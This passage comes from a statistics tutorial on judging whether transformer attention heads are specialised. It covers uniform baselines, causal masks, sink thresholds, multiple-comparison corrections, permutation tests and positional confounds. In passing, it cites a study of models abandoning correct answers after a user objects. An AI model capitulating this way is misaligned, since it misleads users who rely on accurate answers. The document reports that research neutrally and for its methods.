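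Splitting words into pieces can also make the baseline wrong. If a tokenizer splits "contract" into two pieces, the sentence has 11 tokens including its markers, but only 10 units if the researcher counts whole words. A head that attends evenly gives each piece 1/11, so the whole word gets 2/11, or 0.18. That is 1.8 times the 1/10 baseline, only because the word has two pieces. The correct baseline for the summed weight is 2/11. Since tokenizers differ, the same sentence can also have a different n in each model, so raw weights from two models are not directly comparable.

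The easiest of these mistakes to make is counting padding tokens in the sentence length. Software usually fills up the shorter sentences in a batch with dummy tokens so that all have the same length. A mask normally prevents the model from attending to these tokens, so n should exclude them. If a program takes n from the padded length, a 10-token sentence in a batch padded to 40 gets a baseline of 0.025 instead of 0.10, and a head that spreads its attention evenly appears to give every real token four times the baseline. Padding tokens can also appear as query tokens, and their rows should be left out of the averages.

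In a conversation, n counts every token the query token can attend to, including those outside the part under study. Xue and colleagues therefore used two denominators. To show which letters in a sequence received more attention, they rescaled the letters' weights to sum to 1, so the uniform share for each of 40 letters was 0.025. To measure the total attention the letters received, they kept the whole conversation in the denominator.

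As a share of attention to the whole conversation, attention to the current game's letters fell 15%, from 0.0445 in the first three games to 0.0379 in the last three, averaged over all heads in the recorded layers. But the conversation was several times longer by then, so the letters' share under uniform attention had fallen far more. Attention to the current letters had therefore increased relative to the uniform baseline.

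### The baseline under a causal mask

In a causal model, the baseline for the query token at position i is 1/i, so it varies within a sentence. In the running sentence, "not" is the fifth token, counting the markers. The baseline for attention to "not" is 1/6 when the query token is "sign", 1/8 when it is "contract", and 1/10 when it is the end marker.

If a study averages over query tokens, it has to average these baselines too. Six tokens can attend to "not", including "not" itself, and an even head's average weight from them is

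(1/5 + 1/6 + 1/7 + 1/8 + 1/9 + 1/10) / 6 = 0.14

Compared with a baseline of 1/10, this head would seem to attend to "not" 1.4 times as much as expected. If the average also includes the four earlier tokens, whose weight on "not" is necessarily zero, the average drops to 0.085, and the same head seems to attend to "not" slightly less than expected.

The effect is largest for the first token, since every token can attend to it. The first token gives itself a weight of 1, the second gives it 1/2, the third 1/3, and so on. In a text of T tokens, an even head's average weight on the first token is therefore

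(1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/T) / T

The sum in brackets is the T-th harmonic number. For T = 10 it is 2.93, so the average weight is 0.29, almost three times 1/T. For T = 64 it is 4.74, so the average weight is 0.07, nearly five times 1/T.

The exact figures depend on the mask. Seddik (2026), in *How Does Attention Help?*, derives similar harmonic weights for a simplified causal head in which tokens after the first cannot attend to themselves. Each later token divides its attention among one fewer token, so the first token's average rises to 0.38 for T = 10 and 0.09 for T = 64. Seddik also shows that if early tokens carry more of the relevant information, averaging the outputs of such a head recovers it better than a plain average over all tokens.

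Gu, Pang and colleagues (2024) measured attention sinks in *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models*. For each head, they averaged the attention from all tokens to the first token, and counted the head as having a sink if the average exceeded a threshold. Their metric, the percentage of a model's heads with a sink, tended to fall as the text got longer, especially with high thresholds.

They found no principled way to choose the best threshold. They settled on 0.3, which was strict but not too sensitive to length, and fixed the length at 64 tokens for fair comparisons. With these settings, 99% of the heads in LLaMA3-8B had a sink on the first token, compared with 77% in GPT2-XL. The harmonic numbers show how much the meaning of 0.3 depends on the length:

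| Tokens in the text (T) | Even head's average weight on the first token | 0.3 as a multiple of that weight |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.46 | 0.7 |
| 10 | 0.29 | 1.0 |
| 16 | 0.21 | 1.4 |
| 32 | 0.13 | 2.4 |
| 64 | 0.07 | 4.0 |
| 256 | 0.02 | 12.5 |

At 64 tokens, the threshold is about four times the even head's weight, which is a reasonable definition of a sink. In a sentence of nine tokens or fewer, however, an even head would pass the threshold. Setting the threshold at four times the even weight for every length would not work either, because at 10 tokens it would be more than 1, the maximum possible attention weight.

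Gu and colleagues also note that the average must lie between 1/T and 1. The lower limit looks like the uniform baseline, but it is the score of a head in which no later token attends to the first. That score comes entirely from the first token, which can attend only to itself. Excluding this weight gives a cleaner measure, on which a head that attends evenly averages 0.21 at 10 tokens and 0.06 at 64.

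When a text repeats a single token, a head in a real model spreads its attention almost evenly. Gu and colleagues proved that if a model has no information about position, each of t identical tokens gets a weight of exactly 1/t. Most current models encode position, so their weights are only roughly even.

In *It's Not RoPE that Creates Sinks*, Kiya, Ohashi and colleagues (2026) fed such texts to five causal models and applied the same metric with several thresholds. With a threshold of 0.2 and 16 repeated tokens, between 75% and 96% of each model's heads counted as having a sink. With 32 repeated tokens, fewer than 0.3% did. A head that spreads its attention evenly gives the first token an average weight of 0.21 at 16 tokens and 0.13 at 32, so the 0.2 threshold lies between the two.

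Kiya and colleagues attribute the high percentages to normal fluctuations, which exceed a fixed threshold more easily when the baseline is high. But at 16 tokens, a head with perfectly uniform attention would pass the threshold without any fluctuation. Kiya and colleagues conclude that the field needs metrics that account for sentence length.

They also saw the metric fall with length on ordinary text. In one experiment, they forced the 16th token to put all its attention on itself, which turned it into a sink. In Pythia-1b, 60% of heads then passed the 0.3 threshold for that token in texts of 32 tokens, but only 33% did in texts of 256 tokens. Part of the fall comes from the measure itself, because the forced weight of 1 is one of 17 values in the average for the shorter texts and one of 241 for the longer ones. The rest could reflect a weaker preference for the token or the same preference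 spread over more competing tokens, and the percentages alone don't show which.

### Comparing sentences with and without the feature

A natural way to study negation is to compare sentences with and without "not". But adding "not" adds a token, and in English it often adds a form of "do" as well. Counting markers, "The lawyer signed the contract ." has 8 tokens, and "The lawyer did not sign the contract ." has 10.

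Suppose a researcher wants to know whether negation draws attention away from "contract". In an encoder, a head with uniform attention gives "contract" a weight of 0.125 in the first sentence and 0.100 in the second. Any two extra tokens would cause this 20% drop, regardless of their meaning. In a causal model, the effect depends on the query token. "Signed" can attend to four tokens and "sign" to six, so the uniform weight from the verb to "lawyer" falls by a third, from 0.25 to 0.17. The weight from "lawyer" to "The" stays the same because the extra tokens come later.

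The change is much smaller in long sentences. Going from 40 to 42 tokens lowers the even weight by about 5%. The bias therefore matters most for the short, simple sentences that researchers often write for such experiments. It also appears in natural text if the two groups of sentences differ in length. If negated sentences average 20 tokens and the others 16, even attention gives each token a weight of roughly 0.05 in the negated sentences and 0.06 in the others.

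One solution is to keep the number of tokens the same. "The lawyer did indeed sign the contract ." has as many tokens as the negated sentence if the tokenizer keeps "indeed" whole. Another is to compare ratios or odds ratios instead of weights, but this needs some care if "not" itself attracts attention.

Suppose an encoder head favours "lawyer" by a factor of 10 in both sentences and also favours "not" by the same factor. The odds ratio for "lawyer" is 10 in the first sentence but only 5 in the second, because "not" also receives a large weight there. Leaving "not" out and rescaling the other weights brings the odds ratio back to 10, because the head's preference for "lawyer" over the remaining words has not changed. If the odds ratio still differs after this step, the extra words have changed the scores of the other tokens, either by shifting their positions or, beyond the first layer,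 by altering their vectors.

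## Choosing the threshold

Almost no head has a ratio to uniform of exactly 1, so a researcher has to decide how far above 1 the ratio must be for a head to count as specialised. A high ratio can be due to chance when the sample of sentences is small, and even a ratio that is reliably above 1 in a large sample can be too small to matter.

### Rules in use

The simplest threshold is a fixed multiple of the uniform baseline. Pande and colleagues use 3. Xu uses 30 to assign a head to a type, 50 for heads that continue a repeated pattern and 100 for previous-token heads. Such high multiples are possible only because Xu's inputs have 256 tokens, so that by Xu's definition 30 times the baseline is a weight of about 0.12 and 100 times is about 0.39. In a ten-token sentence, no head can exceed 10 times the baseline, so even Xu's lowest threshold would exclude every head.

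The best multiple also differs between models. Xu took the cut-off of 50 from one model, then checked it on three larger ones by disabling all heads above various cut-offs and measuring how often each model still continued the pattern. In OLMo 1B, the two heads above 100 accounted for nearly the whole effect. In Pythia 1B, accuracy reached zero only at a cut-off of 10, which disabled 11 heads. In OLMoE, cut-offs of 30 and 50 selected the same four heads, and disabling them reduced accuracy to zero. This evidence is rough because the intact models were right on only 1% to 5% of the 2,000 test inputs. OLMo, for example, dropped from 20 correct answers to 1.

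Most of a model's heads can also exceed a fixed multiple of the baseline. At 30 times the baseline, 54% to 78% of the heads in these three models count as first-token heads. This may be accurate, since many heads use the first token as an attention sink, but a label that fits most heads doesn't help distinguish specialised ones.

A percentile over heads has the opposite problem. The top 5% of 144 heads is always 7 heads, even in an untrained model whose heads all attend almost evenly. A percentile is a sensible way to choose candidates for further tests, but it can't show that any of them is specialised. Some researchers instead look for an elbow, the point where the curve of sorted scores bends most sharply. Xu found one at 16% to 21% of heads in each of three models. But almost any sorted curve has a bend, so this rule also nearly always selects some heads.

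Other researchers compare each head with the others in standard deviations. Rivière and Trott, for example, described their top head as 3.7 standard deviations above the mean. *Gaze Heads* (2026), a study of models that take images as well as text, describes a method called MaskCD, which adds up each head's attention to the image and flags heads more than 2.5 standard deviations above their layer's mean.

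Under this rule, specialised heads can hide each other. Suppose k of the m heads in a layer give "not" the same high weight, and the rest give it the same low weight. Each of the k heads then lies

√((m − k) / k)

standard deviations above the layer's mean, however large the gap between the two weights. In a layer of 12 heads, as in the base version of BERT, a single such head is at 3.3. Two such heads are at only 2.2 each, so neither passes a cut-off of 2.5. The rule can also flag a head that largely ignores the feature. If the heads give "not" an average weight of 0.02 with a standard deviation of 0.005, a head with a weight of 0.04 is four standard deviations above the mean. In a ten-token sentence, that is less than half the uniform baseline.

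Voita and colleagues classed a head as positional if its largest attention weight fell on the same relative position at least 90% of the time. This rule needs neither a uniform baseline nor a comparison with other heads. An equivalent rule for negation would require the head's largest weight from the verb to fall on "not" in at least 90% of the sentences. A head that picks tokens at random has practically no chance of meeting this threshold.

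The 90% rule ignores the size of the weight, and in a ten-token sentence a weight of 0.11 can be the largest. This didn't matter in the translation models, where every positional head's largest weight averaged more than 0.8. The rule would also miss a head that always gave a weight of 0.40 to "not" and 0.45 to the end marker, unless the researcher excluded the marker.

Voita and colleagues required a syntactic head's accuracy to be at least 10% higher than that of always guessing the most common relative position. They don't say whether they mean 10 percentage points or 10% of the baseline. In one English–Russian model, the head that best linked adverbs to their verbs would pass only under the second reading, because its accuracy was 52% against a baseline of 46%, which is 6 points or 13% higher.

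The table shows how the main rules behave in two extreme cases, given a model with 144 heads and a large sample of ten-token sentences.

| Rule | If no head favours "not" | If most heads strongly favour "not" |
|---|---|---|
| At least 3 times the uniform baseline | None pass | Most pass |
| Top 5% of heads | 7 pass | 7 pass |
| 2.5 standard deviations above the mean over heads | About 1 passes, if scores are normally distributed | None of those heads pass |
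| Largest weight on "not" in 90% of sentences | None pass | Those that rank "not" first pass |

### The test of Pande and colleagues

Pande and colleagues combined a minimum ratio with a statistical test. They fine-tuned BERT-base on four language tasks and took 1,000 inputs per task from the standard test sets. For each input, they calculated every head's sieve bias score (its ratio to uniform) for four roles: attention to nearby tokens, grammatical partners, delimiters and tokens in the same sentence.

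They then ran a one-tailed z-test for each head and role. The null hypothesis was that the head's mean score over all inputs is 3 or less, and the test statistic is

z = (mean score − 3) / (standard deviation / √1000)

The p-value is the probability of a z at least as high as the observed z if the true mean were exactly 3. A head received the role if its p-value was below 0.05, and it could have several roles.

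Testing against 3 instead of 1 is a strength of this design. A head has to exceed 3 by more than sampling error, so a tiny preference doesn't count as a role, even in a large sample.

The choice of 3 is harder to defend. Pande and colleagues pooled the scores for all heads, roles and tasks, found a mean of about 2.8 and rounded it up. They then tested the heads on the same data. With this many scores, no single head has much influence on the mean, so the circularity probably causes little bias. But the cut-off depends on which roles and tasks they included. If the mean had been 3.1, the same method would have given a cut-off of 4. An average over all heads also has no particular connection to what makes a head specialised.

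They also argued that a cut-off of 3 gives clear results, since only 1.8% of the p-values were between 0.05 and 0.95. That percentage is low mostly because the sample is large. Suppose a head's scores have a standard deviation of 3. With 1,000 inputs, the standard error of the mean is 0.095, and the p-value falls in that range only if the head's mean is between 2.84 and 3.16. Few heads would have means that close to any cut-off, so 2 or 4 might have given equally clear results.

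The resulting roles are useful for describing where attention goes, but they are so common that they do little to separate specialised heads from the rest. On average over the four tasks, 73% of heads were delimiter heads, and only 9% (about 13 of 144) had no role. When the roles were divided more finely into nine, one head in layer 7 had eight of them. Between 42% and 89% of syntactic heads, depending on the task, were also local heads.

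A head can also pass a test of the mean without behaving consistently. For example, a head that scores 1 on 90% of inputs and 30 on the other 10% has a mean of 3.9 and a standard deviation of 8.7. With 1,000 inputs, z is about 10.5, so the head passes easily even though it shows no preference on most inputs. The median, which is 1 here, would reveal this.

The results for same-sentence heads raise a further question. Suppose an input consists of two sentences with a and b tokens, so that n = a + b. A query token in the first sentence has a relevant tokens, and its score is highest, at n/a, when all its attention stays within the sentence. For a query token in the second sentence, the maximum is n/b. The highest possible average over all n query tokens is therefore

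(a · n/a + b · n/b) / n = 2

This holds however the tokens are divided between the sentences. If Pande and colleagues averaged scores over query tokens, no same-sentence head could have scored above 3. Yet they report such heads for all three tasks with two-sentence inputs, and in every layer for one of those tasks.

Their paper defines input length only as the number of tokens. It doesn't specify whether special tokens or padding count, or how the scores of different query tokens become one score per input. Counting three markers that belong to neither sentence would raise the maximum only slightly, to about 2.1 for an input of 50 tokens. But if the software padded those 50 tokens to 128 and the length included the padding, the maximum would be 5.1, and the scores for all the other roles would rise by the same factor. A different way of combining query tokens could also explain the result.

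### How often chance produces a high ratio

Take again a head that puts all its weight on one random token in every sentence. With 20 ten-token sentences, it should choose "not" about twice. If it happens to choose "not" four times or more, its average weight there is at least 0.20, twice the baseline. The binomial distribution gives the probability:

P(4 or more out of 20) = 1 − (0.122 + 0.270 + 0.285 + 0.190) = 0.133

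The numbers in brackets are the probabilities of 0, 1, 2 and 3 hits. In a model with 144 heads of this kind, about 19 would reach twice the baseline without tracking anything. The table shows how this changes with the number of sentences.

| Sentences | Chance of reaching twice the baseline | Expected heads out of 144 | Chance of reaching three times the baseline | Expected heads out of 144 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
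| 10 | 26% | 38 | 7.0% | 10 |
| 20 | 13% | 19 | 1.1% | 1.6 |
| 50 | 2.5% | 3.5 | 0.007% | 0.01 |
| 100 | 0.2% | 0.3 | practically 0 | practically 0 |

This is the worst case, since no other way of distributing attention makes the weight on a random token vary as much. If a head instead had the weights from "sign" given earlier, but assigned them to tokens at random in each sentence, twice the baseline would be about 3.7 standard errors above the baseline with 20 sentences, so the head's average would rarely get that high by chance.

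With many sentences, by contrast, even a slight preference can be statistically significant. Suppose a head gives "not" an average weight of 0.105 in ten-token sentences, with a standard deviation of 0.05 between sentences. That average is only 1.05 times the uniform weight, however many sentences are tested. With 20 sentences, a one-tailed test against the baseline gives a p-value of about 0.33. With 1,000 sentences, the p-value is below 0.001, and with 10,000 the average is ten standard errors above the baseline.

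Neither a p-value nor a ratio is therefore enough on its own to identify a specialised head. Reporting the ratio with a confidence interval shows both its size and its precision. With 1,000 sentences, the 95% interval for the head above is roughly 1.02 to 1.08, which is clearly above 1 but too close to it to matter. Another head might have a mean ratio of 3 over 20 sentences, with a standard deviation of 3. Its interval is about 1.6 to 4.4, so its preference is probably real but could be fairly weak.

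The interval should treat each sentence as one observation, because weights within a sentence depend on the same words and so tend to be similar. If a researcher records the attention to "not" from ten query tokens in each of 50 sentences, that gives 50 observations, not 500. In the extreme case where the ten weights within each sentence are equal, counting them separately makes the standard error too small by a factor of √10, or about 3.2.

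Sentences made from a single template can cause the same problem. "The doctor did not sign the form" adds little independent information to the sentence about the lawyer, so the template is the better unit. Aamir and Bin Adil (2026) had a similar problem in *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing*, which studies whether models abandon correct answers after a user objects. Several of their conversations started from the same question, so they calculated intervals by resampling whole questions instead of single conversations.

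### Correcting for the number of heads

If a researcher tests 144 heads that have no preference, each at the 5% level, about 7 will pass by chance. The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides 0.05 by the number of tests, so each head needs a p-value below 0.00035. This keeps the probability of one or more false positives below 5%, but it can miss heads with real but moderate preferences.

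Pande and colleagues describe no correction for multiple comparisons, although they ran more than 2,000 tests. A Bonferroni correction would probably have changed little. For a head with a standard deviation of 3, it would have raised the required mean score from 3.16 to about 3.39.

A less strict approach is to control the false-discovery rate, the expected share of false positives among the heads that pass. The usual method, by Benjamini and Hochberg, ranks the heads from the lowest p-value to the highest. It then finds the last head in the ranking whose p-value is no higher than

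0.05 × rank / number of heads

and accepts that head and all those ranked before it. With 144 heads, the limit is 0.00035 for the first head, 0.0035 for the tenth and 0.0069 for the twentieth. If 20 heads pass, about one of them can be expected to be false. This suits a search for candidates, where a few mistakes do little harm.

Rivière and Trott used a correction of this kind when they tested whether heads attend to a clue such as "marinated" more than they usually attend to the previous token. A single correction covered the tests of every head at every training checkpoint they examined. In the 410-million-parameter model, 11 of the 384 heads passed.

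A multiple-comparisons correction accounts only for the tests included in it, and other design choices can matter as much. *Gathered, Not Admitted* (2026) tested 42 components of a language model by replacing their outputs with outputs from another, randomly paired input. Under four different random pairings, 21, 19, 15 and 23 components passed the Benjamini–Hochberg correction, but only 14 passed all four times. Most of the components that passed only some of the time were individual heads with very small effects, which a minimum effect size would have excluded.

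### The permutation maximum

Another approach bases the threshold on how high the best of all the heads would score by chance. For the negation example, a researcher could pick a random token in each sentence to stand in for "not", calculate every head's score for these tokens, and record the highest score, called the permutation maximum. The researcher would repeat this many times with new random tokens and use the 95th percentile of the maxima as the threshold. If no head has a real preference, the probability that at least one head exceeds the threshold is about 5%.

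Each repetition must use the same random tokens for all heads. Heads often have similar attention patterns, and sharing the tokens preserves that similarity, so the threshold is no stricter than it needs to be. The Bonferroni correction does not account for this similarity. The method still treats "not" as interchangeable with the tokens that replace it, unless the researcher draws those tokens from a group matched on position, type and frequency.

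For independent heads that each pick a random token, the binomial distribution gives the threshold directly:

| Ten-token sentences | Ratio needed in a test of one head | Ratio needed when testing 144 heads |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 2.5 | 4.5 |
| 100 | 1.6 | 2.2 |

With 20 sentences, a single head chosen in advance would need 5 hits to pass at the 5% level, but the best of 144 heads would need 9. Searching through all the heads raises the required hit rate much more in a small sample than in a large one.

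The number of random draws also limits what a test can detect. *What Do Visual-Head Discovery Scores Actually Find?* (2026) compared selected sets of heads with random sets in a model that takes images and text. With 20 random sets, the lowest possible p-value is 1/21, or 0.048. The study covered 12 settings and used the Holm correction, which requires the lowest of 12 p-values to be at most 0.05/12, or 0.0042. No result could pass with 20 draws, however strong the effect. With 250 draws, the lowest possible p-value is 0.0040, and the two settings tested this way both passed.

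Testing 144 heads separately with a Bonferroni correction requires at least 2,879 draws. The permutation maximum requires far fewer because all the heads share one distribution and the threshold is its 95th percentile.

### When two standard deviations are not enough, or too many

A common shortcut is to shuffle the data a few times, calculate the mean and standard deviation of a head's scores, and set the cut-off at the mean plus two standard deviations. The scores under shuffling form the head's null distribution. A head with no preference passes 2.3% of the time if this distribution is normal, but the cut-off can be far too lenient or strict if it has another shape.

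A threshold of two standard deviations above the mean can be too lenient for a head that selects one token at random. Over 20 ten-token sentences, such a head selects "not" twice on average, with a standard deviation of 1.34, so the cut-off is 4.7 hits. The probability of 5 or more hits is 4.3%, nearly twice the rate for a normal distribution. Among 144 such heads, about 6 would pass, instead of about 3 under the normal approximation.

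Aamir and Bin Adil found the opposite error. They searched up to 1,920 heads per model for a signal that the model was about to abandon a correct answer. They scored each head by how well its output, rather than its attention weights, separated conversations in which the model abandoned the answer from those in which it kept it. A score of 0.5 meant guessing and 1 meant perfect separation. To pass, a head had to score at least 0.70, exceed its own mean score under shuffling by more than two standard deviations, and exceed the 95th percentile of the permutation maximum.

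In the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, the best head scored 0.840, above the permutation-maximum threshold of 0.821 but below the head's own cut-off of 0.924. For 150 of the 784 heads, the individual cut-off was higher than the permutation-maximum threshold, even though it should be harder to beat the best of all the heads than to beat one head's chance level.

Aamir and Bin Adil attribute this to heavy-tailed null distributions, in which extreme scores are more common than in a normal distribution. These scores inflate the standard deviation and so raise the cut-off. The best head's score was unusual even compared with its own scores in the shuffles. In every shuffle, the maximum over all heads is at least as high as this head's score, so the head can have exceeded 0.821 in no more than about 5% of shuffles. Aamir and Bin Adil recommend dropping the two-standard-deviation rule in searches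 over many heads and using the permutation maximum alone. By that standard, three models that had failed their test would have passed.

A head can exceed a correct chance threshold for reasons other than the behaviour being studied. In the same model, 57% of first-layer heads exceeded their own cut-offs, although Aamir and Bin Adil argue that heads this early can't yet represent whether the model will give in. The likely reason for the high share is that the conversations they compared also differed in how the user objected, and some heads responded to the wording.

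### Counting the cut-offs tried

Researchers often try several cut-offs and scores before they settle on one, which makes a striking result more likely to arise by chance. *Borrowed Geometry* (Bektursun, 2026) included this search in a permutation test. The study scored 192 heads in six layers of Gemma 4 31B on how much each attends to earlier forms of the same word in English text. A cut-off of 1.5 times the mean over heads selected 38 of them, including all four heads that mattered most when the model's layers were reused for tasks such as copying strings of bits. Four heads drawn at random would all be among the 38 with probability 0.0013.

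The result depends heavily on the cut-off. The top 31 heads include all four, which has a probability of 0.0006. The top 30 include only three, and the probability of including at least three is 0.012, about 20 times as high.

Bektursun therefore shuffled the scores among the heads 10,000 times and, in each shuffle, kept the best result from three types of score and three cut-offs. The probability rose to 0.013, ten times the original figure but still below 0.05.

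This test still doesn't account for the choice to drop one head. The original list of important heads had five members, but the permutations used only the four that had passed. The fifth ranked 114th of 192 on the text score. With all five heads and a single cut-off, Bektursun gives a probability of 0.006. A test that included all five and accounted for the search over scores and cut-offs would give more than 0.013. The four-head test also evaluates the heads as a group, so it doesn't show that any particular one is specialised.

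### A procedure for setting the threshold

Before looking at any scores, the researcher should set aside some of the sentences and write down the feature tokens, the query tokens, the treatment of special tokens, the measure and the smallest preference that would count. For the negation example, this could be the attention from the verb to "not", excluding special tokens, and a ratio to uniform of at least 2. Aamir and Bin Adil assigned each question to one of two groups with a fixed formula based on its identifier, so they couldn't move questions between the groups later. They also published their rules before collecting data. They still chose a poor cut-off, but they could report the result under the original rule next to the result under a better one, and readers can see which rule came first.

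The researcher next calculates the scores on the first group of sentences and sweeps the threshold, for example from 1.5 to 5 in ten-token sentences. At each value, they compare the number of heads that pass with the number that pass when random tokens replace "not". If the same few heads pass over a wide range, as in OLMoE between 30 and 50, the exact threshold matters little. If the set of passing heads changes with every step, the heads' preferences vary gradually, and reporting the whole distribution is more accurate than dividing the heads into specialised and unspecialised ones.

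The researcher then tests the selected heads on the sentences set aside, with the rule unchanged. A head passes if the lower end of its confidence interval, corrected for the number of heads still being tested, is above the chosen minimum. The researcher reports the ratio from these new sentences, because the selected heads' scores in the first group are likely to be inflated by luck. Of the 144 random heads in the earlier example, about 19 reach twice the baseline in the first 20 sentences. Only 2 or 3 of those would reach it again in 20 new sentences, and probably none would in 100 new sentences.

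## When position explains the score

Testing heads on new sentences guards against chance results, but a head can pass every such test without responding to negation. The previous-token head described earlier, with its ratio of 4.5 for "not", will do equally well on the next hundred sentences of this kind, because English usually puts "not" directly before the verb. Using random tokens in place of "not" doesn't expose the problem either, because they seldom fall directly before the verb.

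### How often the feature has to be in the right place

The word "not" doesn't have to precede the verb every time. Suppose a head gives a weight of g to the previous token and divides the rest evenly among the other n − 1 tokens, so each of those gets u = (1 − g)/(n − 1). If "not" stands directly before the verb in a share p of the sentences, its average weight is

p · g + (1 − p) · u

A token picked at random is the previous token with probability 1/n. Setting p to 1/n makes the average weight exactly 1/n, the uniform baseline. The excess over the baseline is

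average weight on "not" − 1/n = (p − 1/n) · (g − u)

For a head that favours the previous token, g is larger than u. Such a head scores above the baseline whenever "not" directly precedes the verb more often than a random token would. The table shows the ratio to uniform attention in ten-token sentences for a moderate and a strong previous-token head.

| Sentences with "not" directly before the verb | Ratio if the head gives the previous token 0.45 | Ratio if it gives the previous token 0.95 |
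|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 25% | 1.6 | 2.4 |
| 50% | 2.6 | 4.8 |
| 80% | 3.7 | 7.6 |
| 100% | 4.5 | 9.5 |

The moderate head needs "not" in the right place in 61% of sentences to reach a threshold of 3, while the strong head needs it there in only 31%.

The same reasoning applies to any offset, meaning the distance and direction from the query token to the key token. If a head's weights depend only on the offset, its average weight on the feature token is the weight at each offset times the share of sentences with the feature token at that offset, summed over all offsets. The head scores above the uniform baseline if feature tokens occur at the offsets it weights most heavily more often than other tokens do.

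Position can also hide a preference. A head that puts 0.45 of its attention on the next token and spreads the rest evenly gives "not" a weight of 0.06 when it attends from "sign", or 0.6 times the baseline. If such a head also had a mild preference for negation, its ratio could still be below 1.

Heads that attend strongly by position are common enough to matter. In BERT, Clark and colleagues found four heads that put more than half of their attention on the previous token, and five that put more than half on the next one. In an input of 128 tokens, half of the attention is 64 times the uniform weight. Such heads still form in newer designs. *Through the Bottleneck* (2026) examines a model with multi-head latent attention, which compresses the information used to compute keys and values into one small vector per token. The model's three strongest previous-token heads scored between 0.948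 and 0.971.

### Local and syntactic heads in BERT

Grammatical relations are even more exposed to this confound than negation, because so many of them hold between neighbouring words. In 2021, Pande and colleagues found that 42% to 89% of syntactic heads in BERT were also local, with an average of 71% over the four tasks. The local and syntactic scores had a rank correlation of 0.73 to 0.85, where 1 means identical rankings.

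The direction of the overlap fits English word order. Heads for subjects tended to attend to following tokens, and heads for direct objects tended to attend to preceding ones. A subject usually comes before its verb and an object after it, so a head that attends from the noun to the verb has to attend forward for subjects and backward for objects.

Pande and colleagues conclude that a head that attends to nearby tokens "invariably" also attends to related ones. Their percentages don't show this, because they give the share of syntactic heads that are local, while the claim is about the share of local heads that are syntactic.

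Nor does the overlap show that position drives these heads, since the two scores partly count the same weights. Suppose a head attends to direct objects wherever they are, and gives "contract" 0.80 when the query token is "sign". "Contract" is two places away, so it also belongs to the local set of five tokens. If the sentence had 40 tokens, the head's local score would be at least

(0.80 / 5) / (1 / 40) = 6.4

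This is more than twice the threshold of 3, although the head has no preference for nearby tokens. One would expect a high correlation whether the heads track grammar, position or both.

### Comparing heads with a fixed guess

A better baseline is the accuracy of always guessing the word at the same offset. Clark et al. and Voita et al. both used this baseline for syntactic heads in 2019, counting a head as correct when its largest attention weight from a word fell on that word's grammatical partner. For direct objects in Clark et al.'s data, the best guess was the word two places to the left, which correctly links "contract" to "sign" in "sign the contract". This guess was right far more often than a random one, which would find the verb 5% of the time in a 20-word sentence.

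The table gives some of their results. Those of Voita and colleagues come from an English–Russian translation model.

| Study | Relation | Best head | Best fixed offset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clark and colleagues | Direct object to verb | 86.8% | 40.0% |
| Clark and colleagues | Determiner to noun | 94.3% | 51.7% |
| Clark and colleagues | Passive auxiliary to verb | 82.5% | 40.5% |
| Clark and colleagues | Noun to the noun it modifies | 70.4% | 70.2% |
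| Voita and colleagues | Verb to direct object | 78% | 41% |
| Voita and colleagues | Adjective to noun | 82% | 72% |
| Voita and colleagues | Noun to adjective | 74% | 72% |

The row on nouns that modify nouns, as in "contract law", shows how much the choice of baseline matters. The head's accuracy of 70.4% is about 14 times that of a random guess among 20 words, but only 0.2 percentage points higher than that of always choosing the next word.

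The same head, head 10 in layer 4, was also the best at linking passive auxiliaries to their verbs, as in "was signed". It was right twice as often as the fixed guess there, so it can't simply be a next-word head. Its result on noun pairs doesn't prove that it attends to the next word in those pairs either, since two methods can be equally accurate and make different mistakes. To find out, a researcher would have to look only at noun pairs in which the partner isn't the next word.

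Researchers still rely on this baseline. In *Do Syntax Heads Influence Model Behavior?*, Timkey and Linzen (2026) studied four heads that an earlier study had selected from the smallest GPT-2 model using Voita and colleagues' rule. The best positional guess for a verb's subject is the word directly before the verb, but Timkey and Linzen's own test sentences put a different noun there. In "The flower by the bed is blooming", the word before the verb is "bed", so a head has to attend further back to find the subject.

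A fixed-offset baseline accounts only for heads that always attend at the same offset. A head might instead spread its attention over the last three words, or attend one word back from verbs and two words back from nouns. Such a head could beat the best single offset without tracking any grammatical relation.

### A positional baseline for negation

Zhao and Bethard (2020), in *How does BERT's attention change when you fine-tune?*, addressed this problem for negation. They asked whether a head could identify the scope of a negation, which is the set of words it affects. They counted a head as placing a word in the scope if the word's largest attention weight fell on the negation cue, such as "not". They recognised that if most scopes were only one word long, a head could identify them by attending to the previous word.

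Most scopes are longer. In the sentence about the lawyer, "sign", "the" and "contract" all fall within the scope of "not", but a previous-token head links only "sign" to it. Zhao and Bethard tried every fixed offset from three words back to three words ahead, and the previous word worked best. Choosing the previous word was right in 83.5% of the cases it picked out, but it found only 11.6% of the words in scope. Its F1 score, which combines the two figures, was 20.4 out of 100. The best BERT head, head 4 in layer 8, was right in 76.2% of its cases, found 41.5% of the words in scope and had an F1 of 53.8.

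The choice of query tokens makes this much harder for a positional head than the usual test. If Zhao and Bethard had counted only the word right after the cue, the previous-token rule would have found every word they were looking for.

A rule that puts every word in the scope had an F1 of 50.7, and the best head did only slightly better. This weakens the claim that the head identifies where a negation ends, but it matters less for the question of position, because a head that attended to "not" from every word in the sentence would still be a kind of negation head.

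To check for looser positional patterns, they predicted the head's attention to the cue from a word's distance from the cue and whether the word was in scope. Both factors were statistically significant, but scope explained far more of the variation (207.7, against 1.5 for distance). This supports their view that the head detects negation, but positional patterns are rarely linear. If attention is high one word away and low everywhere else, a single distance term fits it badly, and the scope term can absorb part of the effect because words in scope tend to be near the cue. A separate term for each offset would avoid this.

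The same head also ranked first when the texts were reviews instead of Sherlock Holmes stories. Zhao and Bethard count this consistency as evidence that the head responds to negation, but a positional head would be just as consistent, since English puts "not" in the same place in both kinds of text.

### Moving the cue

A more direct approach is to move the feature token and see whether the attention moves with it. Rivière and Trott did this in 2025 with their 84 ambiguous nouns. In the original sentences, the cue, such as "marinated" or "friendly", always comes directly before the noun.

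The top head in Pythia-14M was head 2 in layer 3, written (3,2), with an average score of 0.76. Head (3,1) was another candidate because its attention to the cue had grown during training at about the time the model began to distinguish the meanings. Rivière and Trott ran three tests on the candidates.

For each head, they averaged the attention from every token in a sentence to the token before it, and subtracted this average from the attention to the cue. Both heads attended to the cue significantly more than this average at some point in training. Head (3,2) still did at the end, so by this test it is more than a previous-token head.

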